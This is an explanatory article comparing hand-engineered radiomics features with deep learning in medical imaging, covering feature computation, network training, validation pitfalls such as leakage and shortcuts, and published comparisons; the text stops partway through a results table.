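# Deep Learning in Place of Hand-Engineered Features in Medical Imaging, and What It Changes for Validation

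## How hand-engineered and deep learning pipelines turn an image into a prediction

Programs that analyze medical images take in a scan and return a number, such as the probability that a spot in the lung is cancer. For decades, engineers wrote formulas for properties that might matter, such as the spot's volume or the roughness of its texture, and passed the computed values to a statistical model. Values computed from formulas fixed in advance are called *hand-engineered features*. In deep learning, which the field began using in earnest around 2015, a neural network with many layers takes in the pixels directly. It computes its own intermediate numbers, called *learned features*, using weights that are fitted during training to scans with known diagnoses.

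The change from hand-engineered to learned features matters for validation, which means showing that a program is reliable on patients outside its training data. A network can learn features from anything in the pixels that correlates with the diagnosis, and in hospital data that may include traces of the scanner, the hospital or how the image was handled. How serious this problem is, and how much the older programs shared it, depends on how each pipeline turns an image into a prediction.

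Both approaches are decades old. *Joint EANM/SNMMI guideline on radiomics in nuclear medicine* (Hatt, Krizsan and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to the pattern-recognition programs of the 1960s. Robert Haralick's texture measures date from 1973, and by 1976 laboratories were applying hand-engineered features to images of cells. Systematic work on computer-aided diagnosis, in which software helps a doctor read a scan, began around 1980. In the 1990s, researchers computed hand-engineered features from ultrasound, MRI and nuclear medicine scans, often calling this texture analysis, and a few groups were already trying small neural networks on radiological images. The word *radiomics* appeared in 2010. Philippe Lambin and colleagues gave it its present meaning in 2012: computing hundreds of hand-engineered features from a scan and feeding them to a statistical model. Fewer than ten publications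 used the keyword in 2014, compared with almost 2,000 in 2020.

### The hand-engineered pipeline

A patient's chest CT shows a lung nodule about a centimetre across, a rounded spot that may be an early cancer or a harmless scar. The scan is a stack of slices, each a grid of *voxels*, or three-dimensional pixels. Each voxel holds a density in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

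A radiologist first outlines the nodule, or corrects an outline that a program has drawn. The software stores the result as a mask, a second grid with 1 for every voxel inside the nodule and 0 for the rest. Two readers rarely draw the same line around a blurred edge, and every number computed later depends on that line.

*Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016) is the reference manual of an international collaboration, IBSI, that sets definitions for radiomics, and it gives the usual order of the remaining steps. The next step is resampling. CT voxels are often not cubes, and may measure 1 mm by 1 mm within a slice but 3 mm from one slice to the next. Texture formulas compare neighbouring voxels, so without correction the distance between neighbours would vary by direction and by patient. The software therefore interpolates the scan onto a grid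 of cubes. Using 1 mm cubes means inventing values between slices, while using 3 mm cubes loses detail within slices. Zwanenburg and colleagues saw no clear case for either, and no consensus on the best interpolation method. The conservative choice is trilinear interpolation, which blends the eight nearest voxels. The software also resamples the mask onto the same grid, commonly counting a voxel as nodule if at least half of it lies inside the original mask. At this point it can also drop voxels outside a set density range, such as air or bone caught inside the outline.

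Then the software groups intensities into numbered bins, because texture formulas count how often particular intensities occur together, and with hundreds of possible Hounsfield values most combinations would never occur. Under a *fixed bin width* w, a voxel of intensity x goes into bin (x − minimum)/w, rounded down, plus 1. With a minimum of −500 and a width of 25, tissue at 40 Hounsfield units falls in bin 22 in every patient. Under a *fixed number of bins*, the software divides each nodule's own intensity range into equal bins. With 32 bins, the same tissue falls in bin 29 if the nodule runs from −400 to 100, but in bin 18 if a fleck of calcium extends the range to 400.

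For CT with a set density range, Zwanenburg and colleagues accept both binning rules. They advise against fixed-width bins for raw MRI because its intensities have no physical unit. Rundo and Militello (2024), in *Image biomarkers and explainable AI*, a review of both pipelines, report this IBSI advice backwards, pairing fixed-width bins with uncalibrated MRI.

The software then computes the features. The manual defines 172 of them in eleven families. Some describe shape, such as volume and surface area, some summarise the intensities, such as their mean, and the largest group describes texture. Even volume can be computed in more than one way. Counting voxels overestimates the volume of objects of only tens to hundreds of voxels, such as a 6 mm nodule at 1 mm spacing. The manual's preferred method is therefore to wrap the nodule in a mesh of triangles and compute the volume inside. On IBSI's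 small digital test object, counting gives a volume of 592 and the mesh gives 556.

### One texture feature by hand

A *grey-level co-occurrence matrix* records how often each pair of bin numbers sits side by side. Zwanenburg and colleagues illustrate it with a patch of sixteen pixels and four bins:

```
1  2  2  3
1  2  3  3
4  2  4  1
4  1  2  3
```

Reading the rows from left to right gives three pairs per row and twelve in all. The first row yields 1–2, 2–2 and 2–3. The order within a pair should not matter, so the software counts each pair in both directions, which makes 24 entries:

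| | bin 1 | bin 2 | bin 3 | bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bin 1** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **bin 2** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **bin 3** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **bin 4** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing every entry by 24 turns the counts into probabilities p(i, j). *Contrast* is the average squared difference between neighbours:

contrast = Σ (i − j)² · p(i, j)

Pairs of equal bins add nothing. Twelve of the entries differ by one step and add 12 × 1 = 12. The four that join bins 2 and 4 add 4 × 4 = 16, and the four that join bins 1 and 4 add 4 × 9 = 36. The sum is 64, and 64/24 is about 2.67. More than half of that value comes from the two places in the patch where a 4 is next to a 1.

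The formula is exact, but its result depends on the settings used. Vertical neighbours in the same patch give 2.00, and the two diagonals give 2.33 and 2.44, so the software must either average over directions or merge the matrices before calculating contrast. Using coarser bins on the same scan, with 1 and 2 merged and 3 and 4 merged, lowers the horizontal contrast to 0.58. IBSI's benchmark includes a CT scan of one patient's lung tumour, processed under five configurations. The reference value for contrast ranges from about 6 to about 19, depending on the configuration and on how the software combines slices and directions, so a published contrast value means very little without its settings.

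Programs with identical settings can still produce different feature values, because programmers make mistakes and interpret definitions differently. The 2025 review *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)* lists software, outlines and scanner settings among the things that change feature values even on the same data. To address this, IBSI, which began work in 2016, provides test images and reference values. It grades each value by how many teams reproduced it, and the top grade requires ten. According to *Integrating radiomics into holomics for personalised oncology*, the teams agreed on most features, but often only after several rounds of discussion, debugging and re-implementation.

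Most researchers take the formulas from a package instead of writing their own. The open-source Python package PyRadiomics computes about 1,500 features per image on average, because it applies the formulas to filtered copies of the scan as well as to the original. Its front page carries the warning "Not intended for clinical use". The package follows most IBSI definitions, and its feature reference, PyRadiomics' *Radiomic Features*, lists the exceptions. Kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of the intensity distribution are, is 3 higher in PyRadiomics than under IBSI. Binning also differs. PyRadiomics spaces its bins from zero, according to *Pipeline Modules*, the documentation of an older release, whereas the IBSI rule counts from the chosen minimum. For a nodule with values from 54 to 166 and a bin width of 25, a voxel of 76 goes into bin 2 in PyRadiomics, but into bin 1 under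 the IBSI rule if the count starts at the nodule's lowest value.

### Selecting features and fitting the classifier

The pipeline has now reduced the nodule to one row in a table with perhaps 1,500 columns, one for each feature. That is too many for a study of 200 patients, because when features outnumber patients, some will match the diagnoses by chance. Rundo and Militello cite a rule of thumb of at least ten patients for every feature in the model, which would allow at most 20 features here.

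Rundo and Militello describe how researchers usually select features. Researchers discard features that change when a different reader draws the outline, and features that barely vary between patients. Where two features correlate above a threshold, often 0.90, they keep the one that predicts better. They also discard features that vary with scanner type or scan settings, because they know the scanner can affect feature values.

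The remaining features go into a standard classifier. The simplest is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, and turns it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Fitting the model means choosing the weights b that make the probabilities match the known diagnoses as closely as possible. Suppose texture contrast, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, receives a weight of 0.7. If two nodules differ only in contrast, the one with contrast one standard deviation higher has about twice the odds of being cancer, because e^0.7 is about 2. Many studies instead use random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees.

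### The deep network

A convolutional neural network, the usual kind for images, starts from the same nodule, cut out of the scan as a small block. It usually needs no outline or bins. Its basic operation is *convolution*, in which the software slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new image, the feature map.

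The patch from the worked example shows how close convolution is to the older formulas. A kernel with the two weights −1 and +1 subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so the first row, 1 2 2 3, becomes 1, 0, 1. Squaring all twelve differences in the patch and averaging them gives 32/12, or 2.67, which is the horizontal contrast. That texture feature is therefore a convolution with weights chosen in advance, followed by squaring and averaging. A network instead learns its weights from the data, starting from random values or from weights learned in earlier training.

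One layer applies many kernels in parallel, then passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single convolution. The next layer applies its kernels to the previous layer's feature maps. With 3 × 3 kernels, a value in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels of the scan, a value in the second on 5 × 5, and a value in the tenth on 21 × 21. Early layers can therefore respond only to edges and fine grain, while later ones can respond to something as large as a spiky margin. The last layer is in effect a logistic regression, since it applies the logistic formula given above to the final learned features.

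Training needs a *loss function*, a single number for how wrong the predictions are. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual one is cross-entropy: −ln p for a nodule that proved malignant, and −ln(1 − p) for one that proved benign. A malignant nodule with a predicted probability of 0.2 costs 1.61, and one with 0.9 costs 0.11. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight the software computes the slope, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight rises, and then moves the weight a little in the downhill direction:

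new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

In the last layer the slope is (p − y) × h, where y is 1 for malignant and 0 for benign, and h is the learned feature that the weight multiplies. With p = 0.2, y = 1 and h = 1.5, the slope is −1.2, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight by 0.12. The chain rule carries the same error back through the earlier layers, so the kernels change as well. The software repeats this over batches of scans, often thousands of times, for networks that may have millions of weights. The loss is calculated only from predictions and diagnoses, so a kernel that responds to the noise of one scanner counts as much as one that responds to the margin of a tumour if both lower the loss equally.

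### Four ways to use a network

*End-to-end training* fits one network from image to prediction, with no separate step for computing features. It needs many labelled scans, but most hospital studies have only a few hundred.

*Fine-tuning* needs fewer training examples. Engineers take a network already trained on a large collection of images, often everyday photographs, and continue gradient descent on the nodules. Because photographs are two-dimensional, a network pretrained on them usually processes a CT scan slice by slice and loses the context between slices.

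A *frozen encoder* is a pretrained network whose weights are not updated. The software runs each nodule through it once, keeps a few hundred numbers from one of the last layers as features, and passes them to an ordinary classifier. *Foundation models*, large networks pretrained on many images for reuse across tasks, are often used this way. The remaining steps are the same as in radiomics, and so is the problem of having more features than patients.

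*Fusion* combines learned features with hand-engineered ones. The simplest version averages the probabilities from two separate models. Other versions put both sets of features into one table, or feed the hand-engineered features into the network during training. Hatt and colleagues call such combinations hybrid radiomics. They bring back the need for an outline, because hand-engineered features require one.

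### What people still decide

Deep learning replaced the feature formulas, but images still need a good deal of preparation, and Rundo and Militello warn that it can change a network's performance. Most networks take blocks of one size, so developers have to decide how to resize the images. Stretching every nodule to fill the block would erase its true diameter, which is among the better clues to cancer. Developers also choose how to scale intensity. A common method for lung CT clips densities to a range such as −1,000 to 400 Hounsfield units and maps them onto 0 to 1, which gives calcium at 400 and calcium at 900 the same value.

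Cropping requires a person or a detection program to mark where the nodule is, and the width of the crop determines whether it also includes ribs, heart and any tubes. Labelling is the largest job. A study may label a nodule "malignant" based on a biopsy, growth over two years of follow-up or a radiologist's opinion, and these do not always agree. A study that accepts only biopsies leaves out every nodule that looked too harmless to sample.

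### What a reviewer can inspect

| Stage | Hand-engineered pipeline | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the scan | Voxel spacing, interpolation method, density range, binning rule | Block size, resizing method, density range |
| Marking the nodule | The outline, and how well several readers agree on it | The position and width of the crop |
| Features | A formula and a value for each; IBSI reference values to test the code | Weights and feature maps, without names; tests of what information they contain |
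| Fitting | Which features were dropped and why; the classifier's settings | Source of the starting weights, loss, learning rate, rule for stopping |
| Prediction | The weight of each feature, in a simple classifier | Heat maps of influential regions; the change in score when someone edits the image |
| Data | Scanners, hospitals, labels and the division of patients | The same |

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat every calculation in it, but the learned features don't have names that a doctor would recognise. Rundo and Militello rate methods without deep learning as easier to explain, and this is clearly true of a model built on volume and mean density.

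Many of the 1,500 features that a package produces are much harder to interpret. One is called Wavelet-HLH_glrlm_RunVariance. The software first filters the scan to keep rapid changes along the first and third axes and slow changes along the second. It then finds runs, which are unbroken lines of voxels in the same bin, and computes the variance of their lengths. The arithmetic is easy. A five-by-five example in the PyRadiomics documentation has 17 horizontal runs, with a variance of about 0.60. But no radiologist could point to this quantity on a scan or say why it should be higher in cancer. OncoRay's *Feature name references*, the documentation of another radiomics tool, acknowledges that such names "can seem properly arcane to new users". A reviewer can check the value of such a feature against a reference, which is impossible for a learned feature, but may still have no idea what it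 measures.

### Scoring a model, and how the score can mislead

Both pipelines output a probability, so the same measures apply to both. Suppose a clinic flags every nodule whose probability of cancer is above some threshold, in a group with 100 cancers and 900 benign nodules. If it flags 90 of the cancers, the *sensitivity* is 90%. If it leaves 720 of the benign nodules unflagged, the *specificity* is 80%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

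The *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not depend on a threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. If three cancers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two benign nodules score 0.5 and 0.2, the cancer scores higher in five of the six cancer-nodule pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

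Researchers divide their patients into a *training set*, which they use to fit the weights, a *tuning set*, which they use to make choices such as the learning rate or the number of features, and a *test set*, which they leave untouched until the end. Hatt and colleagues note that radiomics papers use "validation" for both tuning and testing, and they reserve the word for tuning. In the common phrases *internal validation* and *external validation*, however, it means testing. Internal validation uses unseen patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation uses patients from other hospitals. Hatt and colleagues also call a test set external if it differs in scanner, period or readers, but add that one that differs only in its dates is weaker evidence than one from another institution.

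A good test score can be misleading if there was *data leakage*, meaning that information from the test cases reached the model during training or feature selection. For example, a researcher leaks the test answers by using all the patients to pick the 20 best of 1,500 features and only then setting some patients aside for testing. A network has the same problem if one patient's first scan is in the training set and the follow-up scan is in the test set.

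*Domain shift* is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later used on. A model trained on 1 mm slices may do badly at a hospital that stores 5 mm slices, even if the training and test sets at the original hospital shared no patients.

A *confounder* is a variable associated with both the image and the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital sends patients with suspicious nodules to its newest scanner and everyone else to an old one. The choice of scanner then affects how the image looks and is also correlated with who has cancer. This confounding comes from how the hospital assigns patients to scanners, so it exists whether or not anyone trains a model there.

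A *shortcut* is a cue that a model uses because the cue predicts the label in the training data, even though it is not the medical finding the model is meant to detect. If a network at this hospital gives high scores to images with the grain of the new scanner, the confounder has become a shortcut. Internal validation would not reveal it, because the test patients were scanned on the same two machines for the same reasons.

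## Comparisons that led deep learning to replace hand-engineered features

Deep networks displaced hand-engineered features because they scored higher, first in public competitions and then in large comparisons on shared images. In most of these tests, the test images came from the same hospitals and scanners as the training images. Any shortcut a network learned in training would therefore have raised its test score too, so the scores alone don't show how much of the advantage came from recognising disease. The advantage also depended on the number of training patients, and it was small and sometimes absent in studies of a few hundred patients, the usual size in radiomics.

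### Early networks and the turn of 2012

*A Survey on Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Litjens, Kooi and colleagues, 2017) begins its history with the period from the 1970s to the 1990s, when programmers mostly chained together hand-written rules, such as detecting edges and then fitting lines and circles. By the end of the 1990s, many developers were training classifiers on examples, but people still designed the features.

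Convolutional networks already existed in 1995, when Shih-Chung Lo and colleagues applied one to lung nodules on chest X-rays. A year later, Berkman Sahiner and colleagues at the University of Michigan trained another to separate breast masses from normal tissue. They had 168 image patches with a mass and 504 without, and reached an AUC of 0.87. Some of the network's inputs were maps of texture features computed by formula, so one of the first networks in mammography combined learned and hand-engineered features.

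The method did not catch on for more than fifteen years. Litjens and colleagues credit its return to better training techniques and faster computers, and date the turning point to December 2012, when a network called AlexNet won by a large margin in the ImageNet contest for labelling everyday photographs.

### The competitions

Medical imaging had its own contests, in which every team worked on the same images and was scored the same way. Pathology came first. At a 2012 contest, teams had to find dividing cells in images of breast cancer tissue. Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA won with a network that classified each pixel from the patch around it. Their F1 score, which balances missed cells against false alarms and has a maximum of 1.0, was 0.78, and the runner-up's was 0.72. However, the training and test regions came from the same five slides. A successor contest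 in 2013 used different patients for training and testing, and the IDSIA group won again with a score of 0.61. The tissue and the labelling had also changed, so the new patients may explain only part of the drop.

The lung nodule contest LUNA16 gives the most detailed record of networks and feature-based systems side by side. Its organisers, Setio, Traverso and colleagues (2016), in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*, used 888 CT scans from seven institutions. The targets were 1,186 nodules of at least 3 mm that three or more of four radiologists had marked. A system's score was its sensitivity averaged over seven settings, from one false alarm in every eight scans to eight in every scan. Seven teams entered complete systems:

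| System | Method | Score, all nodules | Score, 64 non-solid nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZNET | Convolutional networks for both search and classification | 0.811 | 0.663 |
| Aidence | Convolutional networks trained end to end | 0.807 | 0.730 |
| JianPeiCAD | Rule-based search, then a 3D convolutional network | 0.776 | 0.248 |
| MOT_M5Lv1 | 15 hand-engineered features and a small neural network | 0.742 | 0.217 |
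| VisiaCTLung | Commercial product for solid nodules, method undisclosed | 0.715 | 0.033 |
| ETROCAD | Hand-engineered features and a support vector machine | 0.676 | 0.290 |
| M5LCAD | Two older detectors, one using 13 hand-engineered features | 0.608 | 0.156 |

The top three systems all used convolutional networks, but the third was only 0.034 ahead of the best feature-based system. The gap was much wider for non-solid nodules, which look hazy on the scan and are rarer than solid ones but more likely to be cancer. The two systems that used networks from start to finish were far ahead of all the others on these nodules. JianPeiCAD also used a network but did about as badly on them as the feature-based systems, probably because its rule-based search discarded many of these nodules before they reached the network.

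The teams also trained on different data. ZNET used the contest's own scans and *cross-validation*, in which a team splits the patients into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and repeats until every part has served as the test. Aidence trained on scans from a large American screening trial and used the contest data only to check its system. Its score of 0.807 is therefore closer to external validation than ZNET's 0.811, and the small gap between them is reassuring.

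Setio and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their design. Cross-validation trains and tests on data from the same institutions, scanners and protocols, which may inflate the scores. The reference annotations were public, so teams could tune their systems to them. One team with excellent results had to withdraw because a bug kept its network from being reset for each part of the cross-validation, so the network was tested on scans it had already trained on. The annotations were also incomplete. The organisers took 222 supposed false alarms from a combination of networks and removed the obvious errors and the marks close to lesions already annotated. Four expert readers reviewed the remaining 127, of which 69 were accepted as nodules by at least three readers.

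In a second track, the organisers supplied the candidate locations and asked teams only to sort nodules from false alarms. The candidates came from five older detectors, none of which used deep learning. Together they found 1,166 of the 1,186 nodules, but proposed more than 800 locations per scan. All five teams in this track used convolutional networks, and the best scored 0.908. Several of the networks, averaged together, found 96.9% of nodules at one false alarm per scan. The strongest result of the contest therefore came from using convolutional networks to classify candidates found by hand-engineered detectors.

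In CAMELYON16, reported by Babak Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues in 2017, algorithms searched microscope slides of lymph nodes for breast cancer that had spread. Of the 32 algorithms submitted, 25 were deep networks, and the best reached an AUC of 0.994 on 129 test slides. Eleven pathologists working under a time limit averaged 0.810, while one pathologist with unlimited time reached 0.966. The time limit therefore accounts for much of the gap between the pathologists and the best network. The training and test slides came from the same two Dutch hospitals.

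### Retinal photographs and the spread of the method

The most influential result of the period was on diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In 2016 Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google trained a network on 128,175 retinal photographs, each graded by three to seven doctors. They then tested it on two separate sets of images. The AUC was 0.991 on 9,963 images from EyePACS, an American screening service that had also supplied training images, and 0.990 on 1,748 images from Messidor-2, a French collection. At a setting chosen for high specificity, the network found 87.0% of the referable cases in the French images, with a specificity of 98.5%.

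The study by Gulshan and colleagues is one of the few early landmarks with an external test, which used the French collection. They compared their network with ophthalmologists but did not train a system based on hand-engineered features on the same photographs. Their result showed that a network could do the task very well, but they did not measure how much better it was than such a system.

Gulshan's team also put little effort into designing a network for eye images. According to Litjens and colleagues, this study and two other landmark studies of the time used versions of Inception v3, a standard network developed for everyday photographs. A hospital group could download the same network but could not easily obtain 128,000 graded images.

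The survey by Litjens and colleagues covers more than 300 papers up to February 2017, most of them from the preceding year. The number of papers had grown rapidly in 2015 and 2016, and deep learning already dominated the main conferences. Because the survey covers only deep learning papers, it shows how fast researchers adopted the method but not how often it outperformed hand-engineered features. Litjens and colleagues also called the transition gradual and noted that many successful commercial products were still based on hand-engineered features.

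### A network and a feature-based system on the same mammograms

Contest results reflect differences in teams' skill, effort and training data as well as in their methods. Kooi, Litjens and colleagues (2017), a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands with experience in both approaches, made a more controlled comparison. In *Large scale deep learning for computer aided detection of mammographic lesions*, they trained a neural network and a mature feature-based system on the same set of about 45,000 mammogram images.

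Mammography was a natural place to compare deep learning with hand-engineered features because feature-based software was already widely used there. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* (2017) reports that by 2008, radiologists used such software on 74% of screening mammograms in the US Medicare population. However, multicentre studies cited in *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists' Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* did not find that it improved radiologists' performance.

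AuntMinnieEurope's *New neural network outperforms CAD for mammography* (2016) describes a comparison between a feature-based system and a neural network. Both systems started with the same search program, which used five simple features to mark suspicious spots. The feature-based system then outlined each spot and computed 74 features for its contrast, texture, geometry and surroundings. The researchers tried several classifiers on these features and chose a random forest, which nearly always performed best. The neural network instead received the patch of pixels around each spot. The final test used 18,180 images from 2,064 patients, with 271 malignant lesions.

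The network had an AUC of 0.929 and the feature-based system 0.91, as quoted in *A Hybrid Workflow of Residual Convolutional Transformer Encoder for Breast Cancer Classification*. (*Large-scale mammography CAD with Deformable Conv-Nets* (2019) gives 0.941 for the network, which may refer to a version with added features.) The gap was modest and uneven. The network did better when the systems flagged only the most suspicious spots, but the two were about equal when they had to catch nearly every cancer. Performance on the most suspicious spots matters more for the group's long-term aim, a program that reads mammograms on its own, because a screening service can call back only a small share of women.

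Kooi and colleagues then added hand-engineered features to the network, which improved performance at high specificity, mostly because of features describing the spot's location and context. The network's input was only a small patch, so these features supplied information that cropping had removed. The gain therefore supports including more of the breast in the input, but it is only weak evidence that hand-engineered features describe a lesion better than learned ones.

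The group also compared the network with three experienced screening radiologists, who judged the same patches. The network's performance did not differ significantly from that of any individual radiologist (p = 0.10, 0.61 and 0.64), but it did differ from the mean of all three (p = 0.001). The claim in the paper's highlights that the network performs "at the level of a radiologist" therefore applies to individual readers judging isolated patches. In practice, radiologists also compare the two breasts and look at earlier mammograms, which neither the readers nor the network could do here.

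All the mammograms came from one regional screening programme and one manufacturer's machine. This helps the comparison because the network could not benefit from differences between manufacturers, but neither system was tested on another manufacturer's images.

The network clearly saved labour. Designing 74 good features takes years of work with radiologists, and Thijs Kooi told AuntMinnieEurope that his group had reached expert level "with relatively little engineering effort". Kooi also reported that the network kept improving as the group added training examples.

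### Comparisons in small studies

Few hospital groups have 40,000 labelled images. A systematic review published in 2023 covered 69 studies that trained both a deep learning model and a model using hand-engineered features on three-dimensional scans, and reported AUCs for a yes-or-no outcome. About nine in ten studies concerned tumours, and all but one were retrospective. Among studies with a separate internal test group, the median training set was 196 patients.

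| | Internal tests | External tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deep model better | 49 of 66 | 13 of 20 |
| Hand-engineered model better | 13 of 66 | 4 of 20 |
| No difference | 4 of 66 | 3 of 20 |
| Median AUC advantage of deep models | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Fused model better than both | 20 of 28 | 5 of 8 |
| Median AUC gain from fusion | 0.02 | 0.025 |

A single study of this size can't establish much. The median internal test group had 73 patients. If half of them have the disease and a model's true AUC is 0.80, its measured AUC will fall between about 0.70 and 0.90 in 95% of such tests. Comparing two models on the same patients removes some of this noise, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases, but chance could still easily produce a difference of 0.045.

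If the two methods were equally good, though, the internal tally of 49 to 13 would be extremely unlikely. Either deep models were somewhat better, or something in how researchers run and publish such studies favours them. The external tally of 13 to 4 is much weaker evidence, since equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

There are good reasons to suspect some bias. Researchers usually write such papers to present a new network and use the hand-engineered model as the baseline. Some studies tried only one feature selection method and one classifier for the baseline, or computed only a few features. A researcher whose network does badly at first will probably keep adjusting it, and may not publish if it never beats the baseline. Leakage in feature selection or in deciding when to stop training may have inflated either model's results. The review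 used the highest AUC when a paper reported several models.

The effort spent on each model can change which one performs better. In *A comparative study of radiomics and deep-learning based methods*, Astaraki, Yang and colleagues (2021) compared models on 1,297 outlined lung nodules. With basic settings, the end-to-end network reached an AUC of 0.801 and the hand-engineered model 0.792. After the group tried feature selection, class balancing and features from the tissue around the nodule, the network rose to 0.824 and the hand-engineered model to 0.921. A classifier using features taken from a network reached 0.936, and one using both kinds of feature reached 0.938. The hand-engineered model's gain is unusually large, however. Selecting features or balancing classes before splitting the data would produce such a gain artificially, so the result needs repeating on other nodules.

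Pretraining seems to have mattered more than any other choice in the 69 studies. Pretrained networks beat the hand-engineered baseline by a median of 0.07 in internal tests, compared with 0.02 for networks trained from scratch. In external tests, the medians were 0.09 and 0.01. Two-dimensional networks also improved on the baseline more than three-dimensional ones did, perhaps because they were easier to pretrain on photographs. These differences are only suggestive because the groups of studies being compared covered different patients and diseases.

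Valizadeh, Jannatdoust and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic accuracy of radiomics and artificial intelligence models in diagnosing lymph node metastasis*, found 23 studies of models that predict whether head and neck cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Because most of the studies had no external validation, they analysed only internal results. The pooled AUC was 92% for deep learning and 91% for hand-engineered features, with no significant difference.

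Most of those 23 studies tested only one of the two approaches, so the pooled figures compare different patients at different hospitals. The results also suggest that the small studies overestimate accuracy. One with 81 patients reported a sensitivity and specificity of 100%, while the largest, a deep learning study with 1,466 patients and 5,601 lymph nodes, reported a sensitivity of 70.4% and a specificity of 73%. The tasks were not identical, but if the larger study is more accurate, then both pooled AUCs are too high and the one-point gap between them is not evidence that either approach is better.

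### What pretrained networks miss

Using a frozen encoder avoids training a large network on few patients. Demircioğlu, who also carried out the review of 69 studies, tested this approach more fairly than most in *Deep Features from Pretrained Networks Do Not Outperform Hand-Crafted Features in Radiomics* (2023). The study used ten public datasets of CT and MRI scans, with 1,470 hand-engineered features computed per scan and learned features taken from 20 pretrained networks. It tested every feature set with the same five selection methods, three classifiers and ten-part split, and selected features using only the training patients.

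The best deep features reached an average AUC of 0.775 and the hand-engineered ones 0.789, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Only one network, ConvNeXt V2, came close to the hand-engineered features. Networks pretrained on medical scans did worse than the better ones pretrained on photographs, and their AUCs were more than 0.05 below that of the hand-engineered model. The best model combining both kinds of feature reached 0.798, which was not significantly better than hand-engineered features alone.

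Adding only the shape and size features to the deep ones raised the AUC by 0.02 on average, probably because the added features restored information about tumour size that was lost when the images were prepared. Each slice was cropped around the tumour and then stretched to 224 × 224 pixels, so small and large tumours filled the same frame. Demircioğlu did not train the networks any further on the ten datasets, so the study provides no evidence about fine-tuned networks.

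Networks may have difficulty with shape even when the images keep their scale. In *Testing the Ability of Convolutional Neural Networks to Learn Radiomic Features*, Klyuzhin, Lavista Ferres and colleagues trained networks only to reproduce 16 standard radiomic features, using 4,000 real and synthetic PET images of tumours, and tested them on 500 more. The networks predicted size and intensity accurately but did poorly on irregular shape and uneven texture. Learning shape took about ten times as many images as learning size or intensity. A five-layer network had a normalised error of 4.23 for a tumour's diameter and 15.64 for its sphericity, which measures how close the tumour is to a perfect ball.

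A network can in principle represent such features, as the earlier contrast example showed, but finding the right weights from a limited number of examples is hard. If 4,000 images are too few when every tumour is labelled with its exact sphericity, a network trained on 196 patients labelled only "benign" or "malignant" has little chance of learning to measure it. Sphericity may not be necessary, since some other property of the image may predict the diagnosis equally well. But Klyuzhin and colleagues have a reasonable case for computing shape and texture by formula and giving them to the network as extra inputs.

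### The dispute over brain scans

Brain MRI researchers argued over the same question with far larger samples. In *Different scaling of linear models and deep learning in UKBiobank brain images versus machine-learning datasets*, Schulz, Yeo and colleagues (2020) tested how accuracy grows with the number of training examples. UK Biobank is a British health study that has scanned tens of thousands of volunteers. The group compared linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, with more flexible methods, including deep networks.

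The flexible methods outperformed linear models on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, as expected. On brain scans, however, linear models predicted a person's age and sex about as well as deep networks did, and the linear models were still improving as the sample approached 10,000 people. Noise is one possible explanation, because adding it to the digit pictures reduced the flexible methods' advantage. Complicated patterns may exist in brain scans but be too faint to learn from 10,000 examples.

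Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, objected that critics of deep learning often tested it on features computed in advance. This removes its main strength, because a network given a table of regional brain measurements cannot learn its own features from the image. The team trained three-dimensional convolutional networks on whole-brain grey matter maps from UK Biobank, again to predict age and sex, and compared them with standard methods. Here the networks were clearly better, and their accuracy kept rising as the training set grew to about 10,000 people.

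The two results conflict less than the titles suggest. A network needs images detailed enough to contain patterns that the formulas miss, and scans from enough people to learn those patterns. Abrol and colleagues had both. Even their images were far from raw, because software had already aligned each brain to a common template and estimated how much of each voxel was grey matter.

Neither paper is very reassuring for a hospital with 200 patients. Ten thousand people is about fifty times the size of the median training set in the 69 radiomics studies. Age and sex are also unusually convenient targets because they are known exactly for every volunteer, whereas a diagnosis may be wrong or depend on who made it.

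### Foundation models on small groups of patients

Foundation models can help when a study has few patients, because developers can pretrain them on scans without diagnoses. Curia, for example, was pretrained on about 150,000 CT and MRI examinations. *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography* (Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff, 2026) tested whether such pretraining finally gives learned features a clear lead over hand-engineered ones in small studies.

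They used Curia, its successor Curia-2 and DINOv3, a model pretrained on everyday photographs, all as frozen encoders. Against these they set 105 hand-engineered features, computed either slice by slice or on the whole tumour. They combined each set of features with up to seven classifiers, and gave the foundation models an outline of the tumour, an outline of the lungs or no outline at all. Training used 338 lung cancer patients. Testing used 84 others from the same collection and 211 from a second one, and each combination's score was the lower of its two AUCs. Four of the combinations show the pattern:

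| Features and classifier | Outline | Tumour stage | Two-year survival | Tumour type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curia, CatBoost | Tumour | 0.668 | 0.543 | 0.582 |
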